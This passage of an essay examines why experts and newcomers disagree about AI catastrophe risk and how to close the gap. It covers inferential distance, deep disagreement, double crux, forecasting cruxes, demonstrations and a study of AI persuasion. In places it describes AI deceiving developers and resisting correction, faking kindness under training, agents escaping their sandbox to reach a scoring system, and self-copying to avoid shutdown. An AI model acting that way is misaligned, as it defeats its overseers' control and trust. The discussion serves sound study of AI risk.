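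Aumann's second example shows that two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Somebody draws a number from 1 to 4. Ann learns whether it is in the lower or upper half, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, and the claim is that it is either 1 or 4. Ann's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his. As far as he can tell, the number might be 3, and then Ann would know only that it was 3 or 4, so she couldn't rule out that Ben had seen a 4 and was certain of the claim.

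Saying their probabilities aloud resolves this. When Ben says "1/3", they both know that the number isn't 4. If Ann then repeats "1/2", Ben can tell that it isn't 3 either, because she would have dropped to zero if it were. He then moves to 1/2 as well.

If Aumann's conditions held for arguments about AI, inferential distance would hardly matter, because a listener would change their credence on hearing the speaker's, even without understanding the argument. In practice people do not trust each other's credences that much. Aumann notes that even people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic errors. He also reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. The other condition, common priors, is controversial. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information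 would have no rational basis for different credences, but Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this, since people who respect each other do disagree.

The two groups in the eight-week study talked to each other regularly and still finished far apart, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, though the theorem doesn't identify which. A difference in priors is often a difference in unstated premises. Someone who starts at 0.1% because they compare AI to railways and electricity can say so, and others can then dispute the comparison.

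Some starting points may be harder to argue about than others. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (first published in 1985), Fogelin (2005) imagines two people arguing about whether to pick up the fish or the ice cream last. They can settle it because they both know the roads and both want fresh fish and frozen ice cream. He calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a conflict between principles that usually stay in the background. For example, two unbiased, consistent and precise people can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about affirmative action quotas. One may think that only individuals can have moral claims, while the other thinks that groups can too.

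Fogelin doubts that people can resolve such disagreements by bringing the background principles into the open and discussing them, because each principle belongs to a whole system of beliefs and habits that support one another. This challenges the hope of closing an inferential distance, since a speaker might supply all the missing premises and the listener might still have no reason to accept them.

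Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, objects that Fogelin overlooks that people can resolve a disagreement by suspending judgement. If two equally good encyclopedias name different winners of the 1955 World Series, the people who consulted them should both suspend judgement. They then no longer disagree, though they still don't know who won. Feldman thinks the same applies to principles, since a person's evidence must support a principle, count against it or do neither. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, adds that people often reach shared assumptions by arguing, so argument isn't pointless when they start without them. Larry Wright and a co-author separate two claims that Fogelin treats as one. The claim that argument can't settle some disputes is much easier to believe than the claim that nothing rational can.

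The dispute about extinction doesn't look especially deep, since it is mostly about causal claims and forecasts. The disagreement between Kuyda and Huberman over AI companions, discussed in *Why They Disagree*, is closer to Fogelin's idea. Huberman accepts Kuyda's figures showing that the companions reduce loneliness, but doesn't think relief from an artificial partner counts as the good she is trying to measure.

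The most plausible example of a deep disagreement about AI risk is the one over whether an abstract argument can be evidence at all before anyone has data. Even on that question, Lugg's point seems right to me, because experiments on trained systems can give both sides something to argue from. Fogelin warns that deep disagreements needn't be common.

### Motives and group loyalty

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that researchers and executives who make a living from AI have an obvious conflict of interest when they assess its dangers. Companies may also worry about regulation, legal liability and lost profits.

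The same reasoning applies to everyone else. A sceptic who has spent a career on discrimination by algorithms may lose attention and funding if people start to worry about extinction instead. Other sceptics may enjoy being seen as hard-headed. Safety advocates have salaries, grants and book sales that depend on people believing the danger is real, and many would disappoint most of their friends if they changed their minds. Yampolskiy is a well-known pessimist, so he has a reputation at stake too.

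People with a motive to reject a conclusion may check the arguments for it more carefully, without ever lying. Suppose that each hour spent examining a sound argument has an independent 30% chance of turning up something that looks like a flaw. Someone who spends one hour on a welcome argument and up to five on an unwelcome one will reject the first 30% of the time and the second 83% of the time, though every step of their reasoning may look conscientious. Group loyalty can have the same effect, since people hear the standard objections to the other side's arguments from friends and seldom hear objections to their own.

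Field's survey gives little support to the idea that motives explain most of the disagreement. If they did, people in industry should be the least worried, and they were, but only slightly. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 3.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics, a gap that could be chance in a survey of this size. They also disagreed more strongly than academics with the statement that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 compared with 2.29), which is the opposite of what self-interest would suggest. Safety researchers do stand out, but people presumably take those jobs because they are already worried.

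Motives also tell us little about who is right. A tobacco company's chemist and a campaigner against smoking both have motives, but we learned that smoking causes cancer by studying smokers. Fogelin points out that calling someone biased or pig-headed accuses them of resisting reasons they would accept if they had less at stake. To support that charge fairly, the accuser has to find a case where the person did accept such reasons. One example would be an executive who dismisses theoretical arguments about AI risk but relies on equally theoretical ones about AI curing diseases. Another would be a safety advocate who does the reverse.

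### When the listener has found a real flaw

A listener may reject the argument because something is wrong with it. This is most plausible when the listener already has all the background.

Paul Christiano has worked on AI alignment for years. In one online post, he described egregious misalignment, his term for an AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction, as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that developers should be able to avoid. One commenter replied that it seemed completely natural and expected, perhaps because of instrumental convergence. Another was alarmed that Christiano called it "strange" when they both agreed it was the default result of optimising for almost anything, and thought newcomers would be falsely reassured.

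Christiano changed the wording but kept his view. He compared the failure to a file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. Badly written software allows this by default, he argued, but it is still a strange thing for software to do, and careful programmers should be able to prevent it. He also rejected his critic's inference that if something is the default result of optimising for almost anything, it is also the default result of people trying to build a useful AI.

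A third commenter made this point using bridges: most possible designs would fall down at once, but you could reliably make money by betting that real bridges won't. The reply was that this relies on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands up, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Everyone in this exchange understood instrumental convergence. They disagreed about how much it applies to the systems that people will actually build, which is also the main gap that Grace and Thorstad found in the argument.

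Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in September 2021 about what past progress predicts. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, as most important technologies have, and Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. They looked at the same record of Go programs. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about six years ahead of the trend, and later revised this to about ten. He still didn't think the jump showed much, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before, whereas enormous sums were going into AI. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the measure of progress in hindsight because it made the jump look smaller.

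Christiano summed up the dispute by saying that he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, trains and basically everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky would instead say that history in general pointed to a jump. Yudkowsky said that he could equally well have chosen the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and he also had in mind how abruptly humans had pulled ahead of other hominids. Christiano kept asking for a prediction that would show who was right before it was too late to matter, and complained that he wasn't getting one.

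Neither of them was missing a concept, and both considered misaligned AI a grave danger. Their dispute therefore shows that a well-informed person can reject important parts of the pessimists' case, but it doesn't support the view that there is no danger. It also doesn't show that a newcomer who rejects the argument has noticed what Christiano noticed. The newcomer may have reached a sensible doubt through a mistake, such as assuming that an AI would need to hate us to harm us.

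Christiano also said he spends a lot of time telling machine learning researchers that they should be more scared. He uses weaker versions of his critics' arguments, and the researchers mostly don't believe those either.

### Is "inferential distance" an excuse?

A speaker who keeps failing to persuade people can always say that they lacked the background. But if the speaker treats every rejection as proof of missing background, nothing can count against the argument, and only people who agree with it are considered to have understood it.

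A speaker can do this honestly. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how people who look into an unusual claim tend to stop as soon as a round of arguments fails to convince them. Suppose 1,000 people start, and each of five rounds persuades a random 70% of those who hear it, while the rest leave. Only 240 people hear the fifth round, and 168 of them accept it, so believers make up 70% of those who have heard everything. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end, and rejecting any one round was enough to leave them unconvinced, only 17% would have become believers.

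Believers in this situation feel very secure, but they would feel just as secure if the claim were false. Either way, most people who have studied the whole case agree with them, and most people who heard the round of argument at which a particular sceptic left think that sceptic's reason for leaving was a bad one.

Blaming a disagreement on missing background is hardest to defend when the listener knows the subject. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people who make the most pessimistic case about AI mistake a vague argument with hidden assumptions for a proof. One such assumption is that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. A critic replied that Amodei was failing to generalise from how the world works, and suspected him of at least some motivated reasoning.

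Another commenter defended Amodei by imagining an AI whose job is to write software. It might understand that taking over the world would make the software more likely to get written, without attempting it, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code exists. This is an objection to the argument itself, and neither of the critic's diagnoses addresses it. But the critic also replied to it directly, saying that somebody else could then build a more powerful system that does seek power.

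Yudkowsky's essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* gives little support to using a listener's lack of background as an excuse. It makes the speaker responsible for starting from what the audience "already knows or accepts", and its warning about sounding condescending applies to anyone who answers an objection by pointing to that lack. Sometimes the listener will be right to take offence, as LeCun was over Russell's interview.

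The charge is therefore fair against a speaker who can't say which premise is missing. Naming the premise would make the speaker's claim testable, because supplying that premise should make a difference.

### Telling the explanations apart

A rejection alone is almost no evidence for one of these explanations over another, since they all predict it. What the listener can do and say afterwards is better evidence.

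| Explanation | Can the listener restate the argument? | What happens when the speaker supplies a premise? | Do informed people raise the same objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing background | Not at first | The objection changes or disappears | Rarely |
| Distrust of long arguments | Yes | They accept the premise, but their credence hardly moves | Yes, and some raise it against reassuring arguments too |
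| Different starting points | Yes | Their credence moves, but stays far from the speaker's | Yes, if they start from the same place |
| Motives or loyalty | Often only a weak version | A new objection replaces the old one | Mostly people with the same interests |
| A flaw in the argument | Yes | The objection stays, or becomes more precise | Yes, including people with opposite interests |

The first sign is whether the listener can restate the argument, and someone has to judge the restatement. The speaker is the obvious choice, since nobody else knows exactly what they meant. But a speaker who thinks that anyone who understood the argument would agree with it will never be satisfied with a sceptic's restatement. It helps if the speaker says in advance which points a good summary must include.

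After the speaker supplies a premise, the listener's credence, as well as their objections, can help show whether they lacked background or have a motive to disagree. Either kind of listener may drop an objection, but the one with a motive will soon find another and end up as confident as before. Changes in percentage points can mislead, however. If a premise has a likelihood ratio of 5 for two listeners, one who starts at 0.1% moves to 0.5%, while one who starts at 20% moves to 56%. The first looks stubborn despite giving the premise the same weight as the second.

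The filter that removes doubters makes the third sign less reliable. If most sceptics stop listening early, few informed people will raise an objection, even a good one. The eight-week study is less vulnerable to this problem than most evidence because its sceptics listened to the arguments in full and still had doubts.

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A machine learning researcher who doesn't believe Christiano might misunderstand one premise, distrust the argument because it is long, own shares in an AI company, and be right about the bridges.

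## Methods for closing the gap and how well they work

A speaker can find out which premise this researcher has misunderstood and explain it, even though they can't do much about the researcher's shares in an AI company.

### One premise at a time

The basic procedure in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* is to start from what the audience already accepts and support each statement before relying on it. The essay also warns against treating an argument as stronger than the audience has reason to think it is. The speaker in the first section's conversation made this mistake by saying that hardly any goals involve kindness, as though that settled the matter. The listener hadn't heard why developers might be unable to pick a goal that does.

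The conversation might go better if the speaker started with something familiar.

"Suppose a company pays its call-centre staff to keep calls short," says the speaker. "What happens?"

"They start hanging up on people," says the listener.

"Nobody asked them to do that. Developers train an AI in a similar way. They score what it does and adjust it to do more of whatever scored well, but they don't directly write in what it should care about."

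"Then they should score it for being kind."

"They do, more or less. But that produces a system that acts kindly while they're scoring it. It might care about people, or it might care about something else and have learned that acting kindly is rewarded."

"Couldn't they tell which?"

"Not from its behaviour, if it behaves the same way in both cases."

The listener says, "I can see why it might not be kind. But it learned from a huge amount of human writing, and caring about people seems like a simpler way to end up acting kindly than caring about something else and faking it. Why would training produce the more complicated version?"

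"Specialists disagree about that," says the speaker.

The listener now knows that training rewards behaviour and that the same behaviour can come from different goals. They have stopped saying "I don't see why that couldn't happen" and are asking which goals training favours, a question on which Carlsmith disagrees with Belrose and Pope. The speaker could mention Carlsmith's reply that a system with a hidden plan might also have a simple goal. But it would be a mistake to treat the new objection as another gap in the listener's background knowledge.

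Asking questions also shows the speaker which premises to skip. A machine learning engineer would probably interrupt when the speaker mentioned the call centre, and the speaker could then go straight to the disagreement about what training favours.

The essay recommends this procedure but doesn't test it, and an invented listener is more cooperative than most real ones. The closest evidence comes from Field's five-minute readings, which had no detectable effect on opinions, and from the evening at Harvard, which moved newcomers by 12 points. A good test would compare a step-by-step explanation with the same material in a different order and check what people had understood, but neither study did either.

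### Restating the other side's view

A careful explanation can fail if the speaker has guessed wrong about what the listener thinks. *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991; first published 1952) describes a boss, Smith, who tells an employee, Bill, the best way to do his job. Bill says, "Oh yeah?" Smith assumes Bill hasn't understood, so he explains again, clearly and with good evidence. When Bill remains unconvinced, Smith can only conclude that he has been unclear or that Bill is stupid. He keeps explaining, gets frustrated and reasons less well.

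Another boss, Jones, gets the same reply and asks Bill to say more about his job. Roethlisberger, who taught at Harvard Business School, reports that in his experience Jones's approach works better. Smith never finds out what "Oh yeah?" means.

Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist, suggests a rule for doing what Jones does. Before replying, each person must restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". He thinks the main obstacle to communication is our habit of judging a statement from our own point of view before we understand it from the other person's.

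The rule would interrupt the cycle early in arguments about AI. A listener who assumes that the speaker is talking about ambition would have to restate the view as something like "You think a computer would want power, the way a person might." The speaker could correct this immediately, instead of hearing an objection about ambition and concluding that the listener isn't trying. Likewise, a speaker who had to restate the listener's claim that "it will do what it is told" might discover that the listener knows how training works and is relying on it.

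Rogers wrote that when people follow his rule, emotions cool, differences shrink and the remaining differences become rational and understandable. He thought that if labour and management could each state the other's case, some reasonable solution would "almost surely" follow. His evidence was his experience of therapy and small groups, and he admitted that nobody knew how to get the same results with larger groups. He also thought people avoid this kind of listening because it might change their minds.

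John Gabarro, also of Harvard Business School, wrote in a commentary for the 1991 reprint that understanding can improve a negotiation but can't resolve a conflict by itself. He thought Rogers and Roethlisberger had assumed it could. Experiments on this kind of role reversal have found that the results depend on the issue and the situation.

In the eight-week study, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts barely changed. The rule is therefore better at showing people what they disagree about than at ending the disagreement. Anatol Rapoport later added a second requirement, to identify the conditions under which the other person is right. Someone worried about AI might say, for instance, that a system will probably do what it is told in situations like those in its training. The two people can then discuss how much future situations will differ from those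 in training.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught a more structured method called double crux at its workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about claim A look for a claim B that they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about A if they turned out to be wrong about B.

In CFAR's example, one person thinks that middle school students should wear uniforms and the other doesn't. They might find that the first person thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, while the second thinks this is wishful. If each would change sides on learning that they were wrong about this, they have found a double crux. The procedure has five steps:

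1. Find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and choose a specific case.
3. List the beliefs that would change your mind, separately at first, and compare lists.
4. Imagine learning the answer to a shared crux, and check that your view really would change.
5. Repeat with the new claim until you reach something you can look up or test.

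According to the version of Sabien's *Double Crux* in CFAR's handbook, the two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled B. An example is "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they don't, schools shouldn't."

In their 2019 argument, LeCun assumed that people would be able to change a powerful system's objective after noticing a problem, and Russell doubted it. Each might have changed his view considerably if he had turned out to be wrong about that. But nobody could check it in 2019, so they would have needed a further claim that they could test on systems that already existed.

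Some disagreements have no double crux even when both people are reasonable. Someone who believes in an AI catastrophe only because of a chain of premises has to give up the conclusion if any premise fails, so every premise is a crux for them. A sceptic may doubt several of the premises. Suppose they give each of three premises a probability of 0.3, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability of all three is then 0.027. Convincing the sceptic completely of one premise raises this only to 0.09, so no single premise is a crux for them. CFAR recognises that people may have about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, and advises them to say so and carry on.

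The method also needs two willing people. CFAR warns that when someone is already angry, a suggestion to discuss the underlying reasons for their beliefs "sounds like a trap" to them. CFAR also admits that the instructions are weakest on how to find a crux.

That weakness is especially serious when the problem is inferential distance, because people can list only beliefs they already have. A reader of Sabien's version describes using double crux on a question nobody present knew enough to answer, much like people with no medical knowledge debating whether a surgeon is cutting a patient correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have opened a textbook. Similarly, two newcomers to the argument about AI could work through all five steps without discovering that several goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

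Sabien writes that double crux has had some preliminary success but "has yet to receive formal study". A comment on *Double crux a strategy for resolving disagreement*, the LessWrong version of CFAR's essay, suggests that looking for a crux may help mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. If so, another cooperative task might work just as well.

### Forecasting questions as cruxes

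A forecasting question with a deadline removes some of the vagueness, because everyone can agree in advance on what would count as an answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much one good question could change a person's mind. A concerned participant starts with a credence of 25% in an AI catastrophe by 2100. They think some event has a 20% chance of happening, and their credence would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers fit together:

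0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The event would lower their credence by 18.8 points, but they think it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, their credence rises by only 4.7 points. As with the trusting tester, the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

Such a question can be compared with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Measured in bits, the standard unit of uncertainty, the question removes about 5% as much uncertainty as the oracle would. In a matching example, a sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 1% chance would move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. Learning whether that event happened would remove between 9% and 10% as much uncertainty as the oracle would. At least half the participants in each group had a question in this range or better.

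Two people can each learn a lot from a question without moving closer together. Suppose the two examples were about the same event, which would reassure the concerned participant and alarm the sceptic. They start 24 points apart. The gap shrinks to 2.8 points if the event happens and grows to 29.3 if it doesn't. Both accept a 20% chance of the event, so the average gap is still 24 points.

A question can narrow the gap between two people's credences in expectation only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree, neither person's credence changes on average, so the average gap after the answer can't be smaller than the gap they have now.

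Suppose, with invented numbers, that they do disagree about that.

| | Chance of the event | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't | Credence now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 4% | 0.25% | 1% |

The gap will now be 26 points if the event happens and 4.75 if it doesn't. The concerned person expects an average gap of about 22 points and the sceptic expects 9, so both expect it to narrow. Whoever makes the worse prediction about the event will usually have to revise their estimate more.

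The real participants had few disagreements like this about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues found that what people expected to see by 2030 explained little of their disagreement about 2100. The best shared question, whether testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, was therefore expected to close only about 5% of the gap. They also note that if people could expect the answer to some question to greatly reduce a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

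The 5% is an average over possible answers, so the real answer could have a larger effect. It also describes only one question. Several questions together might have more effect, but many of them probably overlap, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure how much.

The most informative questions also differed between the groups. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, so answering one group's questions would often leave the other unmoved. AI's near-term economic effects and most measures of its abilities, which people argue about constantly, were weak cruxes. Whether their peers would change their minds was a much better crux for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among people the participants trust would suggest that surprising evidence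 had appeared.

People may not need to close the gap to agree on what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies, because both are far too high.

### Briefings and books

Structured exchanges take weeks and suit a few dozen people at most. Campaigners who want to reach more people have to explain the argument themselves, usually without finding out what each listener already believes.

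A May 2025 post describes what its writer learned from briefing more than 70 UK lawmakers on the threat from AI. A briefing has a big advantage over an article because lawmakers can say what doesn't make sense to them. But an account by the people giving the briefings can't show what the same lawmakers would have concluded after an hour with an equally good sceptic. A lawmaker's support is also hard to interpret, because they may have understood the argument, trusted the briefer, or decided that even a small risk justifies precautions.

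*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is long enough to include premises that a briefing would leave out. Some readers still finished it with the sort of objection that the listener reached in the reworked conversation. For example, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* doubts whether an AI's motives would have to be safe under extreme optimisation. Explaining further how strange an AI's goals could be wouldn't answer this objection, because it is to the strong version of the premise.

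An online exchange about a similar explanation shows why writing for newcomers is difficult. The explanation was an allegory that compared a trained AI to a complicated shape that passes a test. Many shapes would pass, so nobody knows which one they will get. A critic replied, much as Belrose and Pope did, that training favours some solutions over others. Yet this critic thinks it quite probable that AI will kill everyone, and had given copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to two mathematics professors.

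The allegory's defenders answered that developers still don't know which training data would produce a safe system, and that several simple goals might fit the same data. The critic thought people should then explain this directly. One defender added that he wanted to spend his limited time on policymakers and the public, since sceptical experts were very hard to convince.

Many newcomers won't follow an explanation that starts with how training favours some solutions over others. An explanation that leaves this out may persuade them, but the first informed sceptic they meet can raise an objection they have never heard. Something like this may have happened at Harvard, where the newcomers ended the evening more worried than the experts. A book could address this by presenting each premise with the best objection to it, though that would make the book longer and probably less persuasive.

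### Demonstrations

The sceptics in the eight-week study said real examples of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments had. A demonstration can also shorten the inferential distance, because someone who has watched a system pursue a goal its developers didn't intend no longer needs an argument that this can happen.

Even so, people can interpret the same demonstration differently. Suppose developers have trained some AI agents to score well on tests. During a test of their hacking skills, the agents break out of their isolated environment and into another company's computers to find out how the scoring works.

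Someone worried about misaligned AI would see this as an example of several premises in their argument. On this reading, training had rewarded high scores, so the agents targeted the scoring system and broke through their isolation because it was in the way. The agents would not have needed to hate anyone to do this. A sceptic could reply that the agents were seeking a better score rather than control over people, and that developers had set them a hacking task. On this view, the isolation was badly built and engineers could build it better.

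The two readings differ mostly about what a more capable system would do in the same position, as Russell and LeCun differed over Facebook's algorithm. Such an incident would be strong evidence against the claim that AI systems do only what their developers intend, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control systems that are better at hiding.

A demonstration can widen the gap between a sceptic who starts at 1% and a concerned person who starts at 25%, even when they agree on its likelihood ratio.

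| Likelihood ratio for catastrophe | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 1% | 25% | 24 |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 33% | 32 |
| 10 | 9% | 77% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | 9 |
| 0.1 (reassuring) | 0.1% | 3% | 3 |

A moderately reassuring event easily brings these two together, but an alarming one does so only if it is overwhelming. Years without dangerous behaviour might therefore do more to close the gap than an alarming incident. Rosenberg and colleagues expected a similar effect from their question about copying and shutdown. If testers found no such ability by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried, because AI would have improved for years without developing it.

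When people say what would change their minds, they are only predicting their own reactions. Testing those predictions would mean asking the same people before and after an incident. The 22 participants in the eight-week study would be good candidates because their earlier forecasts are on record. A general poll would be harder to interpret because opinions can change in response to the incident itself, the news coverage or politicians' comments.

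### Persuasion and understanding

Surveys before and after an explanation measure how much people's opinions changed, which is weak evidence of what they understood. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion on a much larger scale, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

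The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Of these debaters, 43 returned after coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive than before.

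The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which reduced its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

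This makes the number of people an explanation persuades, or how much they say they learned, a poor measure of its quality. Presenting many facts is a good way to persuade an audience, but a speaker who wants the audience to understand might spend the whole conversation on two premises. Still, these results don't show that the people who changed their minds learned nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several ways in which more claims could persuade more people, such as making a case look strong or raising the chance that a person hears the argument they are most receptive to. For some listeners, that argument could supply the premise they were missing.

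None of the conversations was about AI risk, and most people already have the concepts they need to discuss government policy. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

If the Harvard newcomers' 12-point rise faded at the same rate, less than 2 points would remain. The effect of a live discussion might fade more slowly than that of a text chat, or more quickly. Asking the newcomers for their estimates again would show how much of the change was left. To learn whether they had understood the argument, the researchers could ask them why an AI trained to act kindly might not be kind, and how a well-informed sceptic would reply.
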